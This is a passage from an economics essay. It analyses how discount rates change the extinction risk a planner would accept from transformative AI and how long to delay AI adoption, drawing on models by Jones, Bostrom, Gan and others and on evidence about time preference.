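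With log utility, the extinction risk the planner would accept first falls and then rises as the planner becomes more patient. At a pure rate of time preference of 3 percent or more, the planner would accept certain extinction after 50 years in exchange for the growth before then. At 1 percent, the planner gives more weight to the catastrophe and accepts a risk of at most 84 percent. At 0.2 percent, the limit rises again because the benefits of compounding growth if people survive outweigh the added concern about extinction.

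How much a planner would give up for safety also depends on when the danger comes. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to have the same fast growth without the risk. They use only log utility, since with higher γ the planner would give up almost everything. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption at ρ = 3 percent and 81 percent at ρ = 5 percent. To avoid certain extinction in 100 years, the planner would give up 92 percent at ρ = 3 percent but only 27 percent at ρ = 5 percent. These shares are much larger than those in Jones's work on safety spending, partly because the people giving up consumption would be growing richer by 30 percent a year. How the shares change with the discount rate is more informative than their size. Two economists with conventional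 discount rates could nearly agree about the value of preventing an immediate catastrophe but disagree sharply about the value of preventing one a century away.

### A danger in every year

AI could also leave society exposed to a small chance of extinction in every later year. Like background risk, a constant yearly hazard h has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. To decide whether to adopt AI, the planner compares the future without AI, discounted at r, to the faster-growing future with AI, discounted at r + h.

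Patience lowers the acceptable hazard with both log utility and γ = 2. The table gives calculated limits for v = 6 when AI raises growth from 2 percent to 10 percent.

| Effective discount rate without AI (r) | Acceptable yearly hazard, log utility | Acceptable yearly hazard, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.55% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |

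The limit on yearly extinction risk sets the shortest expected lifetime for humanity that a planner would accept. With γ = 2, that lifetime is about 1,000 years for a planner who discounts at 2 percent and about 185,000 years for one who discounts at 0.1 percent. Under log utility, the patient planner would accept a 75 percent chance of immediate extinction but refuse a yearly hazard of 0.2 percent, because survivors of an immediate gamble can enjoy growth for as long as the model allows, while a recurring danger would probably kill everyone before they could enjoy most of it.

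Growiec and Prettner also find that a lower ρ reduces the acceptable hazard, in a model where the hazard rises with consumption until it reaches a ceiling. With 30 percent growth and log utility, the highest acceptable ceiling is 2.0 percent a year at ρ = 5 percent and 0.4 percent at ρ = 0.2 percent. With γ = 1.5, the same reduction in ρ lowers it from 0.015 percent to 0.00016 percent. At the level of consumption their results imply, the hazard starts at about 90 percent of its ceiling, so it is nearly constant.

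They also consider a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. For γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, they say that the planner should never adopt such an AI. That is slightly too strong, since adoption must be acceptable if the link between consumption and danger is weak enough. Their equations put the limit at a link for which the hazard starts at roughly 0.004 percent a year.

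A yearly hazard also changes the value of preventing other dangers. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that when people care about their descendants, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so the extinction hazard stays in the discount rate even when ordinary mortality drops out. They argue that people who recognize a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing it.

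The argument is strongest when people can prevent one danger but not the others. Suppose wellbeing is constant, ρ is zero and humanity faces an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year that nobody can reduce. Its expected lifetime is then 100 years, so removing a separate one-time extinction risk of 1 percent adds one year to it. If the yearly hazard were 0.1 percent, removing the same one-time risk would add ten years. But if people can reduce the yearly hazard itself, halving it doubles humanity's expected lifetime, however high the hazard was.

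## How long to wait when delay makes AI safer

If safety research lowers the risk from AI each year, a planner may do better to wait, even when today's risk would be acceptable in a now-or-never choice. Waiting means people go without the benefits of AI for a few years, but the added safety protects everything that comes later. A more patient planner therefore usually waits longer, though patience can shorten the wait if the planner counts only people who are already alive.

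### What one more year of waiting is worth

Let a person's yearly wellbeing be u₀ before adoption and u₁ afterwards. Both stay constant, as does the population, so the planner discounts at ρ. Adoption brings a one-time probability p that everyone dies. While people wait, p falls at a rate of s a year.

If the planner adopts today, the future has an expected value of (1 − p) · u₁/ρ. Waiting another year costs (1 − p)u₁ − u₀, the extra wellbeing that people could have expected in that year. In return, p falls by about s · p, which is the added chance of reaching a future worth u₁/ρ. Waiting stops paying when the cost equals the benefit:

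(1 − p)u₁ − u₀ = s · p · u₁/ρ

Solving for p gives the risk at which the planner should adopt:

p* = (1 − u₀/u₁) × ρ/(s + ρ)

The first factor, 1 − u₀/u₁, is the maximum acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice. It doesn't contain ρ, because the gain from AI lasts as long as the loss from extinction. The second factor lowers the limit because the planner can wait, and it depends heavily on ρ. If AI doubles wellbeing, every planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent in a now-or-never choice. If waiting reduces the risk at 10 percent a year, a planner with ρ = 3 percent waits until it falls to 11.5 percent, and one with ρ = 0.1 percent waits until it falls to 0.5 percent.

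The wait is ln(p₀/p*)/s years, where p₀ is today's risk. The table gives illustrative delays for u₁ = 2u₀ and s = 10 percent.

| ρ | Risk at which the planner adopts | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 2 years | none |
| 3% | 11.5% | 5.5 years | none |
| 1.5% | 6.5% | 11 years | none |
| 1% | 4.5% | 15 years | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 37 years | 23 years |

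When the risk starts at 5 percent, planners with market-based rates adopt at once or within about a year, while the planner with a near-zero rate waits for a generation. Each further tenfold cut in ρ adds 23 years. At exactly zero, the planner never adopts, because one more year without AI is a finite loss and any reduction in risk protects an infinite future. For the same reason, Arrow's planner saved nearly everything when ρ was zero.

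The speed of safety research matters as much as ρ. The next table keeps u₁ = 2u₀ and starts from a 20 percent risk.

| Yearly fall in risk (s) | Delay, ρ = 3% | Delay, ρ = 1.5% | Delay, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 148 years |
| 5% | 1.3 years | 11 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 11 years | 37 years |
| 20% | 5.6 years | 8.7 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years | 11 years |

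If safety research is slow, the impatient planner adopts AI at once, while the patient one waits for more than a century. If it is fast, their waiting times differ by only a few years. Evidence that safety research is fast would therefore resolve much of the disagreement about timing, even without agreement on ρ.

### Getting richer while waiting

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Houlden extended Jones's model to include economic growth without AI and the safety progress that a pause allows. Ordinary growth makes AI less valuable over time, while safety research makes it less dangerous.

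Take Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, v = 6, ordinary growth of 2 percent and an AI that brings an immediate singularity. Wellbeing after adoption is 7. Without AI it is 6 today, and the gap of 1 shrinks by 2 percent a year. The risk at which the planner adopts then shrinks too:

p*(t) = (1/7) · e^(−0.02t) × r/(s + r)

If the choice is now or never and the risk is 3 percent, the planner with r = 2 percent adopts and the one with r = 0.1 percent refuses. If the risk instead falls at 10 percent a year, both planners wait and then adopt. The less patient planner waits about three years, until the risk is 2.2 percent, and the more patient one waits 38 years, until it is below 0.1 percent. Both would refuse a 10 percent risk in a now-or-never choice, but if it falls at the same rate, they adopt after 18 and 53 years.

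Both planners eventually adopt AI because its danger shrinks faster than its benefit. If safety improved by less than 2 percent a year, a planner who found today's risk too high would never adopt, because people's growing wealth would reduce the benefit of AI faster than safety improvements reduced the danger.

### Waiting in a dangerous world

A pause is less attractive if something else could kill everyone in the meantime. Suppose people face a yearly extinction risk h₀ until they adopt AI, and successful adoption ends it. Waiting another year then also costs a chance h₀ of never reaching the better future. The planner adopts when the risk from AI falls to

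p* = [h₀ + ρ(1 − u₀/u₁)]/(s + ρ + h₀)

The table again uses u₁ = 2u₀, s = 10 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent.

| ρ | No background risk | Background risk of 0.1% a year | Background risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | none |
| 3% | 5.5 years | 4.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.5% | 11 years | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 26 years | 7.5 years |
| 0 | never adopts | 30 years | 7.9 years |

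Background risk shortens the delay at every rate of time preference, and it cuts the most years for the patient planner. If AI's own risk starts at 5 percent and the background risk is 1 percent a year, a planner with a near-zero rate adopts immediately instead of waiting 23 years. Background risk is the state risk that makes speed attractive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. This result assumes that AI removes the background risk. If AI only halved a 1 percent background risk, and its own risk started at 20 percent, the delay would be about 2 years at ρ = 3 percent and 10 years at ρ = 0.1 percent.

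The bottom row, with ρ at zero, corresponds to the model in Binder (2021), *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. The formula reduces to h₀/(s + h₀), which doesn't depend on u₀ or u₁. With no discounting, surviving into an endless future is worth more than any number of good years before adoption, so the planner maximizes the chance that humanity survives. Binder assumes an AI risk that falls by 10 percent a year and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which puts the highest acceptable AI risk just under 1 percent. An AI risk that starts at 20 percent takes 30 years to fall to that level.

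Binder's rule is easier to defend than waiting forever, but it requires an estimate of the background risk. Raising that estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent a year shortens the delay by 22 years, roughly as much as raising ρ from 0.1 to about 1 percent when there is no background risk.

### When impatience delays adoption

In all of these examples, a higher ρ brings adoption forward, but this isn't always the case. Waiting another year has one effect during that year and another afterwards. During the year, people get u₀ for certain instead of a 1 − p chance of u₁. Afterwards, AI is more likely to go well for them, unless they died while waiting. At the best adoption date, the two effects cancel out, so one is a gain and the other a loss, and discounting shrinks only the later one.

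If (1 − p)u₁ is greater than u₀, waiting is a sacrifice now for a benefit later, so a higher ρ brings the best adoption date forward. If (1 − p)u₁ is less than u₀, waiting makes this year better and later years worse, so a higher ρ postpones adoption. In the basic model, waiting has no later cost, so the second case can't arise at the best adoption date. It can arise when people might die before AI arrives.

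For example, suppose the background risk is 1 percent a year and AI would make life only 5 percent better, so AI is useful mainly as protection against that risk. With s = 10 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent, a planner with ρ = 0.1 percent waits 7.9 years and one with ρ = 3 percent waits 9 years. The less patient planner waits longer to accept the immediate danger because that planner values safety from distant disasters less.

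### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom studies a case in which waiting does very great harm later. His 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed rested on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In the 2026 paper he takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Those people are dying anyway, so he compares AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal."

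He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which means a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If AI goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and the death rate falls to that of young adults in rich countries, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. In a now-or-never choice without discounting, adopting AI raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

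Discounting makes those extra centuries much less valuable. At ρ = 3 percent, the same formulas give a now-or-never limit of 44 percent instead of 97 percent. At ρ = 5 percent, the limit is 32 percent.

When people can wait, the best delay in Bostrom's discounted model is

t* = (1/s) · ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after adoption. A result of zero or less means launching immediately. The formula applies when life after adoption is longer but no better from year to year. Since ρ appears only in the numerator, raising it always lengthens the delay. People who wait risk dying before they can gain centuries of life, and an impatient person cares less about missing those centuries. Launching risks the next few decades, which such a person still cares about.

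The effect reverses if AI also makes each year of life much better, because an impatient person then wants to reach the better years sooner. The table gives delays calculated from Bostrom's equations, starting from a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent each year.

| Quality of life after adoption | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
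| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

If the risk starts at 20 percent and quality of life stays the same, the delay rises from eight months without discounting to 2.6 years at ρ = 3 percent. If quality of life doubles instead, a planner with ρ = 3 percent launches immediately.

Bostrom says the reversal needs a sufficiently large improvement in quality. His equations put the dividing line at

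u₁/u₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s

If risk falls by 10 percent a year, life after adoption has to be 23 percent better for a higher ρ to bring the launch forward. If risk falls by only 1 percent a year, life has to be about 3.4 times as good. At the 1 percent rate, with a starting risk of 80 percent, raising ρ from zero to 3 percent lengthens the delay from 13 to 27 years even if AI doubles the quality of life.

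As in the basic model, the discount rate changes the optimal wait most when AI gets safer slowly, even if the quality of life stays the same. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, people who don't discount launch at once, but people with ρ = 3 percent wait 29 years. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, both groups wait just under four years.

If p falls by 10 percent a year and ρ is 3 percent, even infinitely good lives after launch would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent. Better lives give people more reason to want to live until launch, but also more to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom finds that the optimal delay is also somewhat longer if people value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. Most people seem to, since few would accept a 50 percent chance of death to double the time they have left.

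Age makes more difference than the discount rate. With ρ = 3 percent, a 50 percent starting risk and no change in the quality of life, the same formula gives a wait of 1.6 years for someone with ten years left to live and 15 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

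The case for adopting AI quickly weakens if other medical advances extend lives first. If death rates fell to Bostrom's post-AI level without AI, his rule would become the basic rule with the small remaining death rate added to ρ, and a lower ρ would again mean a longer wait. If the risk started at 50 percent and lives were twice as good after adoption, the optimal delay would be 14 years at ρ = 3 percent and 19 years at 1.5 percent, compared with 6.7 and 7.7 years at today's death rates. A more elaborate version of Bostrom's model, in which the speed of safety progress changes over time, also gives longer waits at 1.5 percent than at 3 percent once death rates have fallen.

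### Putting off the launch forever

A planner with a constant ρ can choose a launch date and keep to it, but many people discount the next few days much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who decides to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain this hesitation. He warns that the people in charge of AI could likewise postpone the launch a little each time the date arrives.

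Whether such people would postpone or rush AI depends on the same comparison between (1 − p)u₁ and u₀. They would procrastinate if launching meant a danger now and a benefit later. But if AI would make life much better immediately, they would cut short a pause they had planned to complete. A company that expects large profits from its next system seems more likely to end a pause early. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

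A society can keep postponing AI adoption even if each person's preferences are consistent over time. If healthy middle-aged people always control the decision, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group of healthy middle-aged people will be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

### Does it make sense to leave out later generations?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's paper reckless. His main objection is that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom explicitly leaves for later work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations. Häggström describes this as "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed without having to defend it as a recommendation.

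Häggström also argues that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. Someone who cares about future generations has that preference now, so an analysis that leaves it out doesn't fully represent even existing people. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives, but he expects grandparents' wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their parents to roughly cancel out. Neither covers a wish for humanity to continue.

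Even a moderate wish for humanity to survive would lengthen the optimal delay considerably. If each person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life at today's quality, and if ρ = 3 percent and quality of life stays the same after adoption, the delay rises from 11 to about 18 years for a 50 percent starting risk. For a 20 percent starting risk, it rises from 2.6 to 6.7 years. These calculations are rough, and nobody knows how much the average person would give up for humanity's survival. But they show that someone who isn't a longtermist could still want a much longer delay than Bostrom's model implies.

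Bostrom's model also leaves out consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He points out that some of Bostrom's results favor an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk. That is still extreme, but with ρ at 5 percent or less, Bostrom's equations give this result only when waiting barely makes AI safer, reducing the risk by less than about half a percent a year.

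Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In response to similar objections from readers, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it helps policymakers less because the model doesn't include a weight for the person-affecting view. The choice of weight matters because a small weight on the far future can outweigh a large weight on the present when ρ is close to zero.

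### Learning whether AI is dangerous

In the timing models, everyone knows how large the risk is, and research reduces it. When the size of the risk is unknown, waiting can also help people learn it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where evidence appears over time, from learning by doing, where people must use a technology to discover what it does. They place Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) in the first category and Gans (2025) in the second. Impatience makes waiting less attractive, but learning by doing is risky because a technology may be impossible to withdraw.

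To see how ρ affects learning by waiting, suppose AI is either safe or certain to kill everyone once adopted. If it is deadly, researchers find a warning sign with a 10 percent chance each year. If it is safe, no warning ever appears. Each quiet year makes the planner more confident, and a warning stops adoption for good. Write p for the probability that AI is deadly and λ for the yearly chance of a warning if it is. The planner should adopt when p falls to

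p* = ρ(u₁ − u₀)/(ρu₁ + λu₀)

If AI would double wellbeing and the chance that it is deadly starts at 20 percent, a planner with ρ = 5 percent adopts at once. If no warning arrives, a planner with ρ = 3 percent waits about ten months, one with ρ = 1.5 percent waits 6.5 years, and one with ρ = 0.1 percent waits 32 years. These waits are shorter than in the basic model because a warning only saves people from a bad choice, while safety research would also let them have the benefits of AI.

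If people can learn from limited use that carries no risk of extinction and provides half of AI's benefits, they give up much less by waiting for evidence. The planner with ρ = 3 percent then postpones full adoption for about nine years instead of ten months, and the near-zero planner for 39 years instead of 32. With restricted deployment, even impatient people may therefore accept a long delay in the riskiest uses. This works only if the restricted uses are safe and reversible.

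Koh and Sanguanmoo study what a regulator should do when an AI company knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm. They propose an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company may scale up its technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may always go slower. Within their model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have.

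The conclusion holds for any positive discount rate, but the rate affects how tight the limit should be, because the regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. Two regulators with different values of ρ could therefore both favor a speed limit but set it at different levels.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that people run while improving the system. He assumes that the risk when the system is first ready could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and that each test fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Under the best plan, developers launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures, which a fixed launch date wouldn't allow. In most of his examples the expected delay is short but not zero, because safety research is most productive soon after researchers have the finished system to study.

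### Deadlines and short pauses

Regulators can avoid choosing a discount rate by setting limits on danger and delay. Gan finds that whether they can meet both limits depends on how much protection safety research produces. His scenario allows a catastrophe risk of about 5 percent a month across three companies and a delay of at most 12 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. This conclusion doesn't depend on ρ, because Gan discounts only the value of AI services, at 3 percent a year.

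Those services would be easy to weigh against the danger in his scenario. The policy gives up 13 percent of five years of services, or about eight months' worth, and lowers the probability of permanently losing human control from 75 to 8 percent. Suppose losing control would destroy all future wellbeing, and AI services were worth as much as everything else people enjoy. Even at ρ = 10 percent, the protection would be worth 6.7 years of present wellbeing, ten times the value of the lost services.

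The discount rate becomes important when each extra year of delay reduces risk by less. If AI would double wellbeing, a one-year delay that removes ten percentage points of risk is worthwhile at any ρ below about 18 percent. If the delay removes only one point, it is worthwhile only if ρ is below about 2 percent, or about 0.2 percent if the delay lasts ten years. Barnett accepts the first of these delays and rejects the last, as would nearly anyone who uses market-based discounting.

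In Gan's basic scenario, a month's pause early in development reduces the risk of catastrophe more than a later one, because new safety knowledge protects every later system and the current system is still fairly harmless. A 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing power to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Near the end of the 18-month development process, pausing can increase the danger, because the world is exposed to a powerful system while safety research catches up.

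Bostrom reaches a different conclusion because he expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system. He favors moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In Gan's model, the best time to start the pause also moves later, to about month nine, if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Researchers could test these assumptions by checking whether safety methods from one generation of AI still work on the next.

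In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. According to Gan, he argued that this could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. In the basic model with a 20 percent risk that falls at 10 percent a year, every planner with ρ below about 6.7 percent accepts some delay. A two-year delay is worthwhile at any ρ below 4.9 percent, which includes nearly all market-based rates, but a ten-year delay is worthwhile only below 1.7 percent. People who disagree strongly about discounting could therefore all support Amodei's proposed delay but disagree about what to do when it ends.

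That agreement depends on the risk being large and falling quickly during the pause. If the risk starts at 5 percent, a planner needs a ρ below about 1.1 percent to accept any delay. If it starts at 20 percent but falls at only 2 percent a year, the limit is 1.3 percent. Bostrom lists several ways a real pause could do that little to reduce risk. For example, development could move to less careful countries, or chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. An impatient planner would have no reason to support such a pause, and even a patient one would do better to look for a way to make the time more useful.

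## What evidence can fix the rate of pure time preference

Economists have tried to estimate ρ from interest rates, experiments and surveys of experts, and governments have had to choose a value for their projects. These sources give some information about how people weigh the present against the future. But part of the dispute is ethical, and no measurement of people's behavior can settle whether a life in 2200 ought to count for less than a life today.

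### What interest rates can reveal

Market-based discounting infers ρ from observed returns, but the same return fits many pairs of ρ and γ. Separate evidence on γ narrows the range of ρ, but not enough to choose between Stern's 0.1 percent and the 1 percent that Barrage and Nordhaus use. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, put γ between 1 and 1.5 for the United Kingdom and future growth between 1 and 1.75 percent a year. With a safe return of 2 percent after inflation, ρ could then be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1 percent, a range that includes both values.

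The estimate of ρ also depends on which return the economist uses. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites global average returns from 1900 to 2016 of 0.8 percent on short-term government bills and 1.8 percent on government bonds, after inflation. With γ = 1 and growth of 1.5 percent, the bond return implies a ρ of 0.3 percent, while a 5 percent return on riskier investments implies 3.5 percent. Much of the difference between safe and risky returns is a reward for bearing risk, so an economist who puts a stock market return into the simple Ramsey rule counts aversion to risk as impatience.

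Safe returns have the opposite problem. People who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers the safe interest rate. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the Ramsey rule becomes

safe interest rate = ρ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that the last term averages about one percentage point across countries. Allowing for it would raise the ρ implied by the bond return from 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

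Traders are also mortal, and many save mainly for themselves. Growiec and Prettner show that a selfish person with no pure time preference still discounts at m + M, where m is that person's yearly chance of dying and M is the yearly chance of human extinction. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, m is about 2.5 percent. A planner responsible for a constant population has no reason to include m, since births offset deaths. Market rates also cover only a few decades. The British yield curve that Freeman and Groom use ends at 40 years, where the rate after inflation was 2.0 percent in June 2026.

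### Interest rates when people expect transformative AI

A high interest rate could also come from beliefs about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that hope of AI-driven growth and fear of extinction should both raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, or at least save less, and those who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. According to *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), these beliefs should affect even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

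To see how large the effect could be, suppose traders have a ρ of zero and log utility. The table shows the 30-year interest rate that would result from different expectations, and the ρ an economist would infer by assuming ordinary growth of 2 percent and no danger.

| What traders expect over the next 30 years | Interest rate | ρ the economist infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2.0% | 0% |
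| A 20% chance that AI raises growth to 10% a year | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| A 20% chance of extinction | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| A 20% chance of each | 3.6% | 1.6% |

In the last row, completely patient traders look slightly more impatient than the 1.5 percent that Nordhaus once used.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues used the same reasoning to ask whether markets expect advanced AI. Interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. In either case, AI was adding little to interest rates then, so an economist could ignore it when estimating ρ. Ignoring AI will be harder if traders start to take advanced AI seriously.

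The link between growth and interest rates may be weaker than the theory suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." For example, people who expect AI to create treatments that greatly extend life might save more to afford them, which would push interest rates down. An economist would then need to know what people expect AI to produce, as well as how fast they expect the economy to grow.

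### Mistaking danger for impatience

Fear of extinction causes a more serious error, because a government might mistake it for a lack of concern for the future. Suppose people have no pure time preference but believe that humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. They would then discount future wellbeing at 1 percent a year, and a policy that halved that annual risk would raise the value of the future from 100 to 200 years of present wellbeing.

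Now suppose the government observes the 1 percent discount rate and treats it all as impatience. It then adds the 1 percent extinction risk separately and discounts at 2 percent. At that rate, the future is worth only 50 years of wellbeing, and halving the extinction risk raises this to about 67. The government therefore values the policy at about 17 years of wellbeing, while its citizens value it at 100.

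Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which greater danger also weakens people's own incentive to prevent it. They compare learning of a higher extinction risk with being diagnosed with a terminal illness. In their model, the extinction news increases impatience at least as much as the diagnosis does, and by more if people care about their descendants.

They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a policy will reduce the risk of extinction can support it and lower their discount rate at the same time. This covers any AI safety measure that people expect to work. A government that estimates a discount rate once and holds it fixed would miss the drop in that rate, so it needs to keep ρ separate from the risk it is trying to reduce.

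### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading economics journals between 2000 and early 2014. It asked what values of ρ, γ, growth and the safe interest rate a government should use worldwide for periods of more than 100 years. It also asked for an overall discount rate, which did not have to follow the Ramsey rule.

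Among the 180 economists who gave a value for ρ, zero was the most common answer, and about 38 percent chose a value between zero and 0.1 percent. The median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, with answers as high as 8 percent. The United Nations climate panel wrote in 2014 of "a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero pure rate of time preference," but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm that consensus.

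A planner who wanted to follow the experts would still have to decide how to combine their answers. In Jones's singularity case, with γ = 2 and a constant population, the most common answer implies accepting no extinction risk, the median implies accepting up to 2.9 percent, and the mean implies accepting up to 5.1 percent.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 46 they found, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers.

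| Pure rate of time preference | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share choosing zero | 25% | 64% |

A few high answers account for most of the philosophers' mean. With so few responses, these figures are only a rough guide to what philosophers think. But most of the comments also reject the idea that timing matters in itself.

The economists and philosophers agree much more closely on the overall discount rate for money. More than three-quarters of the economists and all but one of the philosophers would accept 2 percent. Nesje and colleagues put each group's median views into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model. The median philosopher chose a lower ρ than the median economist (0.075 percent versus 0.5 percent) but a higher γ (1.25 versus 1). These differences roughly cancel, and both sets of values lead to about 1.4°C of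 warming by 2100.

In a growth-versus-extinction model, the differences don't cancel. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, with v = 6 and a constant population. The economist's values give a maximum acceptable extinction risk of 62 percent, and the philosopher's give 4.1 percent. Part of the gap comes from assuming that growth never stops. If it stops once people are 1,000 times as rich as today, the maximums fall to 22 percent and 2.5 percent. Experts who would choose almost the same climate policy could therefore differ by a factor of about nine in the extinction risk they would accept from AI.

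The survey answers may also include some background risk. Respondents in both groups who argued for a positive ρ most often cited the possibility that humanity might not survive. One economist suggested about 0.2 percent for catastrophic risk. A planner who takes ρ from the surveys and adds background risk separately may therefore count some of that risk twice.

Several respondents doubted that a survey could determine the right value of ρ. One economist wrote that economists have little special expertise in choosing it, and some philosophers wanted a democratic process to choose it. The surveys are good evidence that experts disagree about ρ, but a majority of experts can be wrong about ethics.

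### How people discount in experiments

Experiments measure impatience more directly than interest rates do. A researcher might offer people $100 today or a larger sum later, and vary the larger sum to find out how much they need in return for waiting. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 studies of this kind. The average discount rate was 80 percent a year and the median was 37 percent.

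Matousek and colleagues think the average is too high because researchers tend to leave out negative or near-zero estimates, which look implausible, while keeping high estimates that are just as imprecise. Four corrections for this gave averages between 15 and 33 percent, and they prefer the most cautious one, which gave 33 percent. They acknowledge that some experiments can't produce a negative rate because they always offer more money for waiting. Negative results from those experiments would be missing even if researchers reported everything they found.

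At 33 percent a year, a life ten years from now would count one-seventeenth as much as a life today, and a life 50 years from now about one 1.6-millionth as much. Hardly anyone would accept those weights as a basis for public policy. People don't seem to save this way either. Growiec and Prettner note that economists usually need a discount rate of only about 5 percent to match the behavior of whole economies.

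Private impatience over months is weak evidence about how to weigh one generation against another. Someone who takes $100 today instead of $130 next year may need to pay the rent, or may not trust the researcher to pay later. In most experiments, researchers also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person receiving it, so they can mistake a temporary shortage of money for a high discount rate. Even a perfect measurement would describe how people weigh their own present against their own future. A person who is impatient for a reward may still believe that their great-grandchildren's lives matter as much as anyone's.

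The results also depend heavily on the experiment's design and participants. Matousek and colleagues find that people are less patient about health than about money, and that laboratory experiments give higher rates than field experiments. Studies of students show more impatience than studies of broader groups. Using real rather than hypothetical payments makes no consistent difference. To apply these results to AI, a planner would have to decide whether extinction is more like losing money or losing health, which can't be determined from the experiments.

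### What governments use

Governments need a discount rate even when economists disagree about it. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, dated February 2026, sets a rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years of a project. That rate is the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic risk, and 2 percent for growth with γ = 1. The Treasury cites research that puts plausible values of ρ between zero and 1 percent.

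The 1 percent for catastrophic risk covers events such as natural disasters that could disrupt a project. It also includes a small premium because public projects usually bring the largest benefits when people are already well off. It is not an estimate of extinction risk, which at 1 percent a year would leave humanity only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century, so economists who build growth-versus-extinction models shouldn't use it as their background risk.

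Freeman and Groom recommended several changes in June 2026.

| Part of the British discount rate | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Catastrophic or project risk | 1% | 1% |
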